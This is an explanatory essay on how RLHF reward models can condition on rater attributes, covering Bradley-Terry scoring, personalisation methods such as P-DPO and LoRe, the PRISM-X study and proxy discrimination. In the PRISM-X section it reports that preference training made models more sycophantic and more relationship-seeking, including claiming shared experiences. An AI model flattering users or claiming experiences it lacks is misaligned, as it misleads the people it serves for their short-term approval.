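# Whose feedback counts when reward models condition on rater attributes

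## How ratings become a reward, and who is affected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements about which outputs are better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes it as arguably the most common approach to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. The people who supply the judgements are called raters, annotators or labelers, and for the best-known systems they are mostly paid professionals. Their judgements train a reward model, a program that scores any output, and those scores guide the training of the AI system.

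A standard reward model receives no information about who made each judgement. In some newer versions, designers also give the model a rater attribute, meaning any recorded or inferred fact about the rater, such as age, survey answers or past ratings. This is called conditioning, and it means the same output can score differently depending on the attribute. Conditioning could allow AI systems to serve people who disagree with one another, and it raises the question of whose feedback counts, and how much.

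### From comparisons to scores

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with RLHF and related training answered in two sentences.

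RLHF relies on most people being able to compare two answers and pick one, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for what makes an answer good. Human ratings are no longer the only source of guidance, since developers can often check mathematics and code automatically and AI judges now supply part of the remaining feedback. Lambert reports, however, that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset. Human raters mostly shape style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify, and they are likely to disagree about these.

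Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular reply about how healing takes time. Suppose the AI system produces both a secular reply (A) and a religious reply (B). A rater reads both and picks one, and the choice is added to a dataset of many thousands of others.

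The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The rule that links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the gap. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent.

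Each judgement in the data shifts the scores a little, and the shift is larger when the model gave that judgement a lower probability. When A scores 1 point above B, a vote for A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters chose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The gap therefore encodes something like a vote share, at least in the simple case where a pair's scores depend only on votes about that pair. Real datasets have far fewer votes per pair, and the reward model has to generalise from similar prompts.

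Next, the AI system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states that training ideally ends with the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the system was equally likely to write A or B at the start, and A scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, it now writes A 73 per cent of the time. With β = 5, it writes A more than 99 per cent of the time, so a 73 to 27 split among raters can lead to users seeing A almost every time.

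Some information is lost before any of this arithmetic starts. Many rating forms ask how much better one answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, and Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss. A rater who finds the secular reply wounding and a rater who slightly prefers the wording of the religious one then count the same. Raters can also choose only from the replies they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew replies four at a time from leading language models, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a reply expressing traditional values, a category that includes religious belief. Explicitly asking a model for four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60 per cent. Under the ordinary procedure, raters might well never have seen reply B.

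### One score for everybody

The scores in the formula are not labeled by rater, and the model assumes that one set of scores holds for all raters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a formal assumption and lists differences between annotators as one way real data violate it. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting ratings as noisy observations of a common truth.

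The 73 to 27 vote for A could arise in two ways. All hundred raters might be unsure, each picking A about 73% of the time, or 73 secular raters might always pick A while 27 religious raters always pick B. The votes, and therefore the fitted scores, are the same in both cases, but the 27 votes are noise only in the first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify such a mixture of raters, and that doing so takes rankings of at least three answers. Knowing which raters were religious would quickly distinguish the two cases here, which is the basic statistical argument for conditioning on rater attributes.

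The noise assumption is partly reasonable, though, because raters do get tired, misread instructions and judge things they know little about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fatigue, instructions and expertise alongside disagreement about values as influences on the data, and defends the Bradley-Terry model only because it gives a simple training objective. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes a case where the assumption fits well. If a company hires raters purely to extend its own judgement to new cases, a rater who departs from that judgement has made a mistake, and averaging the mistake away does no harm. It is less clear that the 27 religious raters have made a mistake.

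### What designers can know about a rater

Conditioning needs data that links each rating to a person, which not every dataset provides. Zhang and colleagues compare three datasets. An early one from Anthropic, on helpfulness and harmlessness, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, but they can't be separated by rater. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a dataset built from 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models, in which every rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, also distinguishes between its 3,603 raters.

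PRISM illustrates the range of rater attributes. Participants supplied demographics, including age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and country of birth. They also answered survey questions about how often they used language models and how much they cared about qualities such as factuality or creativity, and described their values in a few sentences of their own. The dataset groups ratings by participant, so it also contains each person's rating history.

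A rater's values can also be inferred. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a rater's past ratings and write a short description of the values that might explain them, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". The rater never stated these values, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles are guesses.

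Designers may withhold some information about raters from the reward model, especially demographics. A demographic fact that they choose to withhold is an excluded attribute. One reason to exclude an attribute is privacy. People may not want a company to hold data on their religion or ethnicity, and PRISM offered "Prefer not to say" on every demographic question. Another reason is legal risk. Under US law, treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex is called disparate treatment, and using race as a model input exposes designers to that accusation, whether or not it would succeed.

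Conditioning on demographics also risks stereotyping. A score "for women over 60" applies the tendencies of some of these women to all of them, and Sorensen and colleagues point to earlier work in which alignment to groups reduced the variation within each group. Their moral argument is that people don't choose their country of birth but can at least examine their values and endorse or revise them. Leaving demographics out also seems to sacrifice little accuracy in many settings. In their tests, demographics usually did little to improve predictions of ratings, except in a US opinion survey where political affiliation was highly informative.

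*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that participants viewed personalisation more favourably when it used preferences they had given explicitly than when it relied on inferences from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Personalisation based on an inferred value profile is arguably the less favoured kind, even when the profile contains no demographics.

Designers can collect a rater attribute without giving it to the reward model. Sorensen and colleagues still see good reason to gather demographic data, so that designers can check for disparities between groups.

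### The rater, the group and the user

"The system learned from women's ratings", "the system reflects what women want" and "the system serves women well" are easily confused claims about different people. The first is about the women who did the rating, the second is about the group a designer assumes they speak for, and the third is about the women who use the finished product.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, openly acknowledges the distance between the raters and the people affected. The company hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another on nearly three in four comparisons, and most comparisons got only one rating. Researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, customers supplied the prompts, and the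 resulting models affected the customers' own users and the wider public.

The raters for DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) all lived in the United Kingdom. 81 per cent were white, and the share of Caribbean raters rounded to zero. If a reward model trained on their ratings had taken ethnicity as an input, a few people would have represented everyone who shared their ethnic label, and some labels might have had almost no raters.

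Sometimes the rater and the user are the same person. In the PRISM-X experiment, 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later and talked to models, one of which used an individual setting learned from each person's earlier ratings. They preferred it to a generic model, although it did only marginally better than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

Most users of a deployed system will not have this history. PRISM-X's method gives unknown users a generic setting learned across all the raters. Other designers might ask users for the relevant attribute, infer it from their conversations, or fix one value for everybody. The attribute describes the rater during training, but someone has to decide what value to use after deployment, and users get answers that don't suit them if that decision is wrong.

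Other people appear only in the text. Suppose a hearing user asks for a joke about deaf colleagues and a hearing rater judges the result. The word "deaf" is in the prompt even if the designers removed disability from the rater's profile. Evidence that a reward model scores text about deaf people unfairly is therefore not evidence that rater attributes leak. Rater attributes can still matter to the people a text affects, though. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggested that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, labelers from that group might deserve more weight. Giving them more weight requires knowing which raters belong to that group, which may be the information the designers excluded.

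### Two charges against the practice

The first criticism is that permitted rater attributes reintroduce demographics that the designers deliberately excluded. Such an attribute is a proxy, meaning that it carries information about an excluded attribute and has its effect partly because of that information.

Some evidence supports the suspicion. Sorensen and colleagues grouped raters using value profiles written without access to demographics. On the opinion survey, one cluster was almost exclusively conservative and another mostly liberal, so the grouping reflected political ideology, which is quite different from race or sex. On ratings of toxicity in chatbot conversations, the clusters were spread almost evenly across every demographic group, so the effect seems absent there.

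The second charge is that some groups' preferences affect the final score, and so the system's behaviour, more than others' without anyone having decided that they should. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, and that standard reward learning can act as a hidden social welfare function, a formula for trading one person's satisfaction against another's. Methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem.

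Experiments give this concern some support. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) varied who gave the feedback, along with technical choices such as the rating scale and how disagreement was handled, and the trained models' behaviour changed with these choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the opinions implicit in existing reward models with those of different sociodemographic groups. The overall level of agreement depended mainly on the model tested, but the relative pattern across groups was consistent from model to model. The researchers take this consistency as a reason to examine more closely whom reward models represent.

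This second problem can also arise without conditioning. A reward model that receives no rater attributes can't use one as a proxy for an excluded attribute, but it still has to turn a 73-to-27 vote split into a single pair of scores.

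## Ways to condition a reward model on a rater

Conditioning turns the score r(x, y), for a reply y to a prompt x, into r(x, y, a), where a is the rater attribute. The Bradley-Terry rule stays as it was:

P(a rater with attribute a prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A, a) − r(x, B, a))

For the secular reply A and the religious reply B, the gap can now be positive for secular raters and negative for religious ones. Researchers usually call this a personalised reward model, as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) does. The methods differ mainly in what *a* is and where it comes from.

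An attribute has an effect only if it changes the gap between the replies' scores. If a rater's religion added 3 points to every reply's score, the extra points would cancel in the formula, and again later when the scores are used to train the AI system. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each reply only with other replies to the same prompt. This removes a uniform shift but keeps any preference among the replies.

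### Writing the attribute into the input

The simplest method is to describe the rater in words. Designers add a line such as "The rater is a 62-year-old Catholic who values tradition" before the prompt and the reply, then train the reward model on the whole text. They must know the attribute for every rater, so they have to decide in advance what to record. The model learns how the attribute relates to the ratings from the ratings themselves. For example, if Catholic raters chose religious replies more often, the model will learn that preference.

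Older models represent the rater numerically. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes several, including jury learning, which joins numerical representations of the text, the rater, and the rater's demographic group.

Someone who has never rated anything can get a personal score immediately by supplying the same kind of description. But two people with the same description always get the same score, so the risk of stereotyping remains. The description doesn't have to come from the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) derived summaries from users' past interactions for training data without a profile field, and a model also inferred the text of Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles.

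All of this depends on training the model on many descriptions, paired with the ratings of the people they describe. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) tested simply adding a profile to the input of an ordinary reward model. They took 127 questions, some about political and social opinions and others about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that a new haircut looks bad. GPT-4o wrote one response to each question. Three existing reward models then scored the same response seven times, once with no profile and once with each of six psychological profiles in front of the question.

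The table gives the change from the score without a profile, in standard deviations, for two of the six profiles.

| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable user | Driven, assertive user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-8B | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa-RM | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork-8B | −1.12 | −1.02 |

Harry and colleagues tested only one response per question, so their results can't establish their conclusion that an AI system trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise distressed users and one trained with Skywork would learn the opposite. If a profile lowers the score of every response to a question by the same amount, the shift cancels in training. DeBERTa and Skywork also gave lower scores with both profiles, by nearly equal amounts, which looks more like an effect of adding a long block of unfamiliar text than of the user's distress. Harry and colleagues treat any change in score as a fault,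 but conditioning is meant to change the score. Their results do show that a profile's effect on an ordinary reward model's scores depends heavily on which model the developer picks.

Demir and colleagues provide better evidence of a shift that would not cancel. They found that a Skywork reward model scored the same response higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The increase was larger for responses originally written for those prompts, so it changed the gap between responses' scores. These prompts described users rather than raters, but a reward model that takes written attributes would receive either description as text.

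### Learning a vector for each rater

Designers can give the model a rater ID instead of a description of the rater. Each ID is linked to a vector, a list of numbers that initially holds no information about the rater. Training adjusts the vector along with the rest of the model so that it helps predict that person's choices. The designers need to know only which ratings came from the same person.

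A full vector for every rater is a lot to learn from a few ratings each. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, therefore offer a version in which raters share components:

e_i = w_i1 V_1 + w_i2 V_2 + … + w_iK V_K

The vectors V_1 to V_K are common to everyone, and only the K weights belong to rater i. Their training method, P-DPO (personalised direct preference optimisation), has no separate reward model. It places e_i in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words, and adjusts the AI system directly. A score still exists implicitly: a reply scores highly for rater i if training has made it much more likely than before when e_i is in the input. P-DPO uses each comparison twice:

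loss = −α log σ(gap for rater i) − (1 − α) log σ(gap for the generic rater)

Each gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. The generic rater has its own vector, e_0, which every comparison in the dataset helps train. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Li and colleagues tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They replaced ten annotators' choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The model was given no description of these preferences, but it learned to write long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. Li and colleagues count the empty output as correct, since someone who always prefers the shorter text would in theory like an empty one best. A real person who likes short summaries presumably still wants a summary, so training can make the model exaggerate a preference well beyond anything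 in the comparisons.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the idea of shared components to the scores themselves:

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iK R_K(x, y)

Each R is a complete reward function, and a rater's weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are two components, where R_1 scores the secular reply A 2 points above the religious reply B, and R_2 scores B 2 points above A. For a rater with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 points higher than B's, and the rater chooses A about 83 per cent of the time. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, A's reward is 1.2 points lower than B's, and the rater chooses A about 23 per cent of the time.

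When a new person arrives, the components stay fixed and the system fits only the short list of weights, using a few of that person's comparisons:

w_new = the w that minimises Σ log(1 + e^(−w · [R(chosen) − R(rejected)]))

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind arrived at nearly the same design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They tested it on artificial raters who liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. With ten comparisons from a new rater, the model correctly predicted that rater's other choices about 70 per cent of the time. Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to each new rater did no better than leaving the pooled model unchanged. It seems that the original training has to distinguish between raters for the model to learn the components on which they differ.

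Those components come from the original raters, and a new rater can only be modelled as a weighted mix of them. If nobody in the training data cared about religious comfort, no set of weights is likely to capture it. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters also has limits, because the bound that Barreto and colleagues derived on the model's error eventually stops shrinking if the number of raters stays fixed. If the weights must be non-negative, the model also can't represent a rater who dislikes something that every component favours. Freedman (2026) drops that rule in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* so that one person can dislike what another likes. Freedman also notes that the components are not inherently interpretable, so designers may not know what a rater's weights mean.

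### Inferring a hidden variable from a few ratings

A method from 2024 avoids even the fitting of weights. Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treats whatever makes raters differ as a hidden variable z. It could reflect someone's life experience or just a taste for detailed answers. One network, the encoder, reads a few of a person's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, written q(z | ratings). A second network scores replies as r(x, y, z). Training maximises

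average of log P(the rater's choices | z) − λ · KL(q(z | ratings), p(z))

The first term is higher when z helps predict what the rater chose. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a standard normal distribution in every dimension, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps raters' z values close enough together that a new rater's z is likely to fall in a region where the scoring network has already trained.

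Here too, the designers must know which ratings came from the same person, but they don't need demographics. The encoder infers the rest, including the uncertainty in its estimate of each person, and Poddar and colleagues use that uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask for next.

The method can also end up as a single reward model while still looking personalised. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained it on data from two or four types of rater, each type caring about a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The encoder put all the types in one cluster. They also created an opposite for each rater by swapping the chosen and rejected reply in every comparison. In models that had failed, the encoder gave the rater and the opposite practically the same z, and the scoring network no longer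 used it. To fix this, they train the encoder to give opposite raters mirrored values of z.

Newer methods still start from a few past comparisons. The method in *Using Context Is Not Enough* updates a small set of the model's parameters as the model reads these comparisons. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) had a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, infer a person's reward function directly from examples. They proved that, for a simplified transformer, simple choices between two replies can leave an error that no number of examples removes. In their analysis, adding the time a person took to choose solves this problem because response time carries information about the strength of a preference, though it also means recording one more fact about each rater.

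### Choosing an attribute for the user

Whoever picks the value of a for a stranger who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" largely decides whose values shape the reply.

In theory, there is a strong case for using the user's own attribute. Barreto and colleagues compare choosing a reply before and after learning who the user is. If 73 users want A and 27 want B, a system that doesn't know who the user is does best by always writing A, which suits 73 of them. Writing A 73 per cent of the time, which may seem fairer, suits only about 61 on average (0.73 × 73 + 0.27 × 27). A system that knows who the user is before it replies can suit all 100.

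This choice gives the most influence to the user's own feedback, if there is any. A user who only declares that they are Catholic gets responses that Catholic raters liked. Li and colleagues accept that a single set of preferences, rather than tailored ones, may be reasonable for factual accuracy and safety.

A developer can instead fix one value of *a* for all users. Setting *a* to "grief counsellor" would give everyone the replies grief counsellors preferred, assuming enough of them had rated. Other raters' feedback would count only through what the model learned from everyone, such as the shared components. Users who disagreed with the counsellors would have no say, but they could see why if the developer published the setting.

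A generic default tends to follow the majority. In the experiment with Reddit summaries, the generic vector e_0 produced long summaries, much as ordinary pooled training did, so a new user who liked short ones would have got the long ones that the seven annotators liked. Li and colleagues also prove that the pooled estimate lies further from the smaller group's preferences than from the larger group's. If the split comes from 73 secular raters who always prefer one response and 27 religious raters who always prefer the other, the pooled estimate of 73 per cent is 27 points away from the secular raters and 73 points away from the religious ones.

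The developer can also score each reply under many attribute values and combine the scores, but the method of combining them can change which reply wins. Suppose 73 secular raters each prefer reply A by 0.5 points and 27 religious raters each prefer reply B by 2 points. Averaging gives A a lead of 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 2 = −0.175, so B wins. If each rater's predicted preference counts as one vote, A wins by 73 to 27. Averaging gives strong preferences more influence, but it assumes that a point means the same for everyone. Poddar and colleagues warn that learned scores can differ greatly in scale from person to person.

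An average can also favour a reply with uneven scores. A reply that scores 4 under one attribute and 1 under another beats a reply that scores 2 under both. Demir and colleagues average a reply's scores across prompts that differ only in the user's race or gender, and they acknowledge this weakness in their method. Freedman instead uses a vote, in which a jury of personal reward models ranks the candidate replies. In simulations, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change which reply won.

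### What returning raters preferred

Many tests of these methods use artificial raters or language models that play users. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues instead had their 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second had further training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third had P-DPO training and used the participant's own vector. The fourth had a prompt describing the participant, using either demographics alone or a fuller summary that included past ratings. The conversations covered a topic of the participant's choice, the participant's values, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing.

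| Model | Favourite after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| P-DPO with personal vector | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The personal vector scored only about 1.5 points higher than pooled training. When participants ranked the models after full conversations, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The model that used written descriptions did poorly partly because it wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to choose longer ones.

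Earlier simulations had suggested a larger benefit from personal vectors. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of PRISM participants, and it preferred P-DPO models to one with ordinary pooled training in 62 to 66 per cent of cases. Kirk and colleagues checked this kind of role-play against real judgements. Given the same four conversations as a participant, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. The human result therefore deserves more trust, at least for a model of this size.

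The prompts may also help explain the small gain. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled data can learn which replies suit which kinds of prompt. For example, when a grieving user mentions prayer, the prompt already contains information that a rater vector would otherwise have to supply.

Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree. The two models with PRISM training scored 0.50 points higher on a ten-point sycophancy scale than those without it, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which includes claiming shared experiences. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. The increase is an average over both trained models, so it is not evidence against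 personal vectors in particular, but it does weaken the case for relying on a user's own ratings, because what people reward in a short conversation may be bad for them over time.

When participants reread what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their views. Psychological profiles inferred from text look much less stable. Harry and colleagues compared posts by the same Reddit users in different forums and found that about 74 per cent of the variation in the inferred profiles was within individuals rather than between them. A profile inferred from one conversation may therefore mostly describe that conversation rather than the person.

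Participants also found explicit methods much more acceptable than inferred ones, rating them 74.2 and 52.5 respectively on a 100-point scale. They rated inference from psychological characteristics among the least acceptable methods. P-DPO's personal vectors come from deliberate ratings, which people accept, but a new user who doesn't want to rate or describe anything can only be given a default chosen by someone else or an inferred attribute.

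## What makes one trait a proxy for another

Almost any attribute a reward model uses will reveal something about the attributes its designers left out. Answers to a survey about tradition tend to vary with religion and age, and a person's past ratings may vary with their politics. If such a correlation were enough to make an attribute a proxy, designers could condition on almost nothing. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed the existing definitions and found that some depend on statistics, some on causes and some on intentions.

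A permitted attribute P is a proxy for an excluded attribute T if P predicts T and the model relies on P at least partly for that reason. This definition is based on how the model uses an attribute because the objection to conditioning is about that use. Definitions based on correlation or intention alone fail when P correlates with T but also matters in its own right.

### Prediction, function and intention

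On the statistical account, P is a proxy for T whenever knowing P helps someone guess T. In a segregated American city, a zip code is a proxy for race in this sense even if nobody uses it. The account is easy to apply to data that contain both attributes, but whether P is a proxy depends on which people the data cover. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company sells a hiring program worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it isn't clear which correlation counts. Whether P is a proxy also depends on what other information the model has. The language people speak at home is a much better predictor of whether they are immigrants when the model also has their country.

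Two of Tschantz's examples suggest that the statistical account counts too many traits as proxies. It makes a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant a proxy for race because the two correlate, even though the test is also the natural way to predict who will develop sickle cell anaemia. It also makes a gym customer's locker room a proxy for sex, even when a program uses the locker room to predict which exit the customer wants to be picked up from. The locker room reveals the customer's sex almost perfectly, but it predicts the exit because of where it is in the building.

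Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, also require that the proxy influence the output. They describe a bank that serves four zip codes, two mostly white and two mostly black. If the bank lends only in the white zip codes, it is using them as a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, it makes no use of race, although each applicant's zip code still reveals it. To tell these cases apart, Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions:

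association = 1 − [H(X | T) + H(T | X)] / H(X, T)

X is something the model computes from its inputs, such as whether the applicant lives in an approved zip code. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if X and T are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when X's value is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person.

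X can be an intermediate step because a model can build a proxy from inputs that seem harmless, or contain one that its outputs don't reveal. Suppose the bank also approves people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably turn it down. Approvals may then no longer correlate with race, although one step of the calculation still sorts applicants by race. Datta and colleagues find such steps in decision trees and linear models by examining the program itself. They leave deep learning, which reward models use, to future work.

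Measuring association in both directions can miss an obvious proxy. Suppose half a population are women and 4 per cent of the women are pregnant. Everyone who is pregnant is a woman, but because so few women are pregnant, the association is only about 0.02. Yet in Dekker, a 1990 case that *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes, the European Court of Justice regarded pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. The definition still counts the locker room as a proxy, because it is strongly associated with sex and influences the prediction. Datta and colleagues rely on human judges to decide which proxy uses are acceptable.

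In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) count a neutral practice as proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because it affects a protected group disproportionately. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that promotes African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because these variants are more likely to run in members' families. If the model had each customer's genetic data, membership would probably not improve its predictions, so membership is a proxy for genetic information.

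Membership is probably not a proxy for race, even if Black customers end up paying more. It would be just as useful in a model that included each customer's race, assuming that factors such as income explain any racial differences in life expectancy. Likewise, the locker room is not a proxy for sex and the sickle cell test is not a proxy for race, because each would still be useful in a model that already included that trait.

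Prince and Schwarcz argue that whether a proxy lasts depends partly on why the excluded attribute is predictive. The gene for Huntington's disease directly causes the illness, so a model without genetic data will always gain from a substitute such as family history. Sex predicts car insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully, so insurers may have less need to know a driver's sex as sensors in cars record how people drive. If a job suits tall people and a model lacks applicants' heights, it might infer sex from viewing habits and height from sex. This would be unnecessary if it had the heights. Similarly, if ethnicity predicts ratings because of raters' experience of abuse, asking about that experience could make a proxy for ethnicity less useful.

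On the intentional account, P is a proxy for T because someone chose it to reach T. The classic example is redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. Intention matters for blame but is a poor guide to what a trained model does. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that discrimination by data mining is almost always an unintended result of the algorithm. On the intentional account, a designer's guilt would depend on whether they picked an attribute to track ethnicity, regardless of whether it did so or what the reward model learned.

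| Permitted attribute and its use | Excluded attribute | Predicts it? | Useful for that reason? | Chosen for that reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locker room, to predict a gym exit | Sex | Yes | No | No |
| Sickle cell test, to predict the disease | Race | Yes | No | No |
| Facebook group, to price life insurance | Race | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Facebook group, to price life insurance | Genes | Yes | Yes | No |
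| Neighbourhood, in redlining | Race | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How an omitted attribute loads onto a permitted one

Statisticians know the functional kind of proxy as omitted variable bias. Suppose an outcome Y, such as whether a rater flags a comment as offensive, depends on both attributes:

Y = α + βT + γP + error

β is the effect of the excluded attribute, and γ is the effect that P has of its own. P also predicts T:

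T = c + δP + error

If the model can't see T, the second equation takes its place in the first:

Y = (α + βc) + (γ + βδ)P + error

The model therefore gives P a weight of γ + βδ. The proxy effect, βδ, is zero if T has no effect on the outcome (β = 0) or if P does not predict T (δ = 0). The statistical account uses only δ, so it counts the locker room as a proxy for sex. But among people who use the same locker room, sex has no effect on which exit they use, so β is zero and so is the proxy effect.

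Imagine two equally large groups of raters. The first flags a comment 60 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The designers exclude group membership from the model's inputs but allow the answer to a survey question. In the first group 80 per cent of raters answer yes, and in the second 30 per cent do. Within each group, raters flag equally often whichever answer they give, so the answer has no effect of its own and γ is zero.

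If each group has 100 people, 80 in the first group and 30 in the second say yes. These 110 people flag the comment at a rate of (80 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3) / 110, or about 52 per cent. The rate for the 90 who say no is (20 × 0.6 + 70 × 0.3) / 90, or about 37 per cent. A model given only the answer will learn these two rates.

The formula gives the same result. The first group makes up 73 per cent of those who say yes and 22 per cent of those who say no, so δ is about 0.505. β is 0.30, so βδ is about 0.15, which is the 15-point difference between the predictions for the two answers. A question that has nothing to do with flagging therefore reproduces half of the 30-point gap between the groups.

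The gap between the groups' average predictions is smaller because some people in each group give the less typical answer. The model predicts an average of 48.8 per cent for the first group and 41.2 per cent for the second, a gap of 7.6 points, or a quarter of the original. When P has no effect of its own, this fraction equals the squared correlation between P and T.

Adding more questions restores more of the gap. If the survey had five questions like this one, with answers independent of one another within each group, 68 per cent of the gap would return and the average predictions would differ by about 20 points. Real answers are correlated within groups, so each extra question usually adds less than this calculation implies. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination inevitable when a forbidden trait has predictive power that no permitted data capture more directly. Under the formula,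 this holds if the permitted data carry any information about the trait, but the effect may be small.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would behave similarly. Suppose the raters choose between the comment and a milder version, and the same percentages prefer the milder version. The score gap in its favour would differ by 1.25 between the two groups and by 0.62 between the two survey answers. These differences do not cancel in training because they change the gap between the scores.

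Now suppose the permitted attribute is whether the rater has ever been a target of online abuse, again with shares of 80 and 30 per cent. Having been abused raises the chance of flagging by 20 points, and belonging to the first group adds 10 points among people with the same experience. A model without group membership gives the experience a weight of 20 + 10 × 0.505, or about 25 points. Roughly a fifth of that weight is a proxy effect. Deleting the attribute would remove that fifth along with the larger part, which is the effect of the abuse itself.

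In this example the groups' average predictions differ by about 12.5 points, and 10 of those points come from the experience itself. A gap between groups is therefore not enough to show that a model is using a proxy.

An auditor can detect the proxy effect by training the model with and without T and comparing how heavily it relies on P. In the survey example, the answer's weight would fall from 15 points to zero once the model included the groups. In the abuse example, it would fall from 25 to 20. The test can also show that an attribute is not a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz cite a study by Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum in which one car insurer's credit-based scores did not act as a proxy for income.

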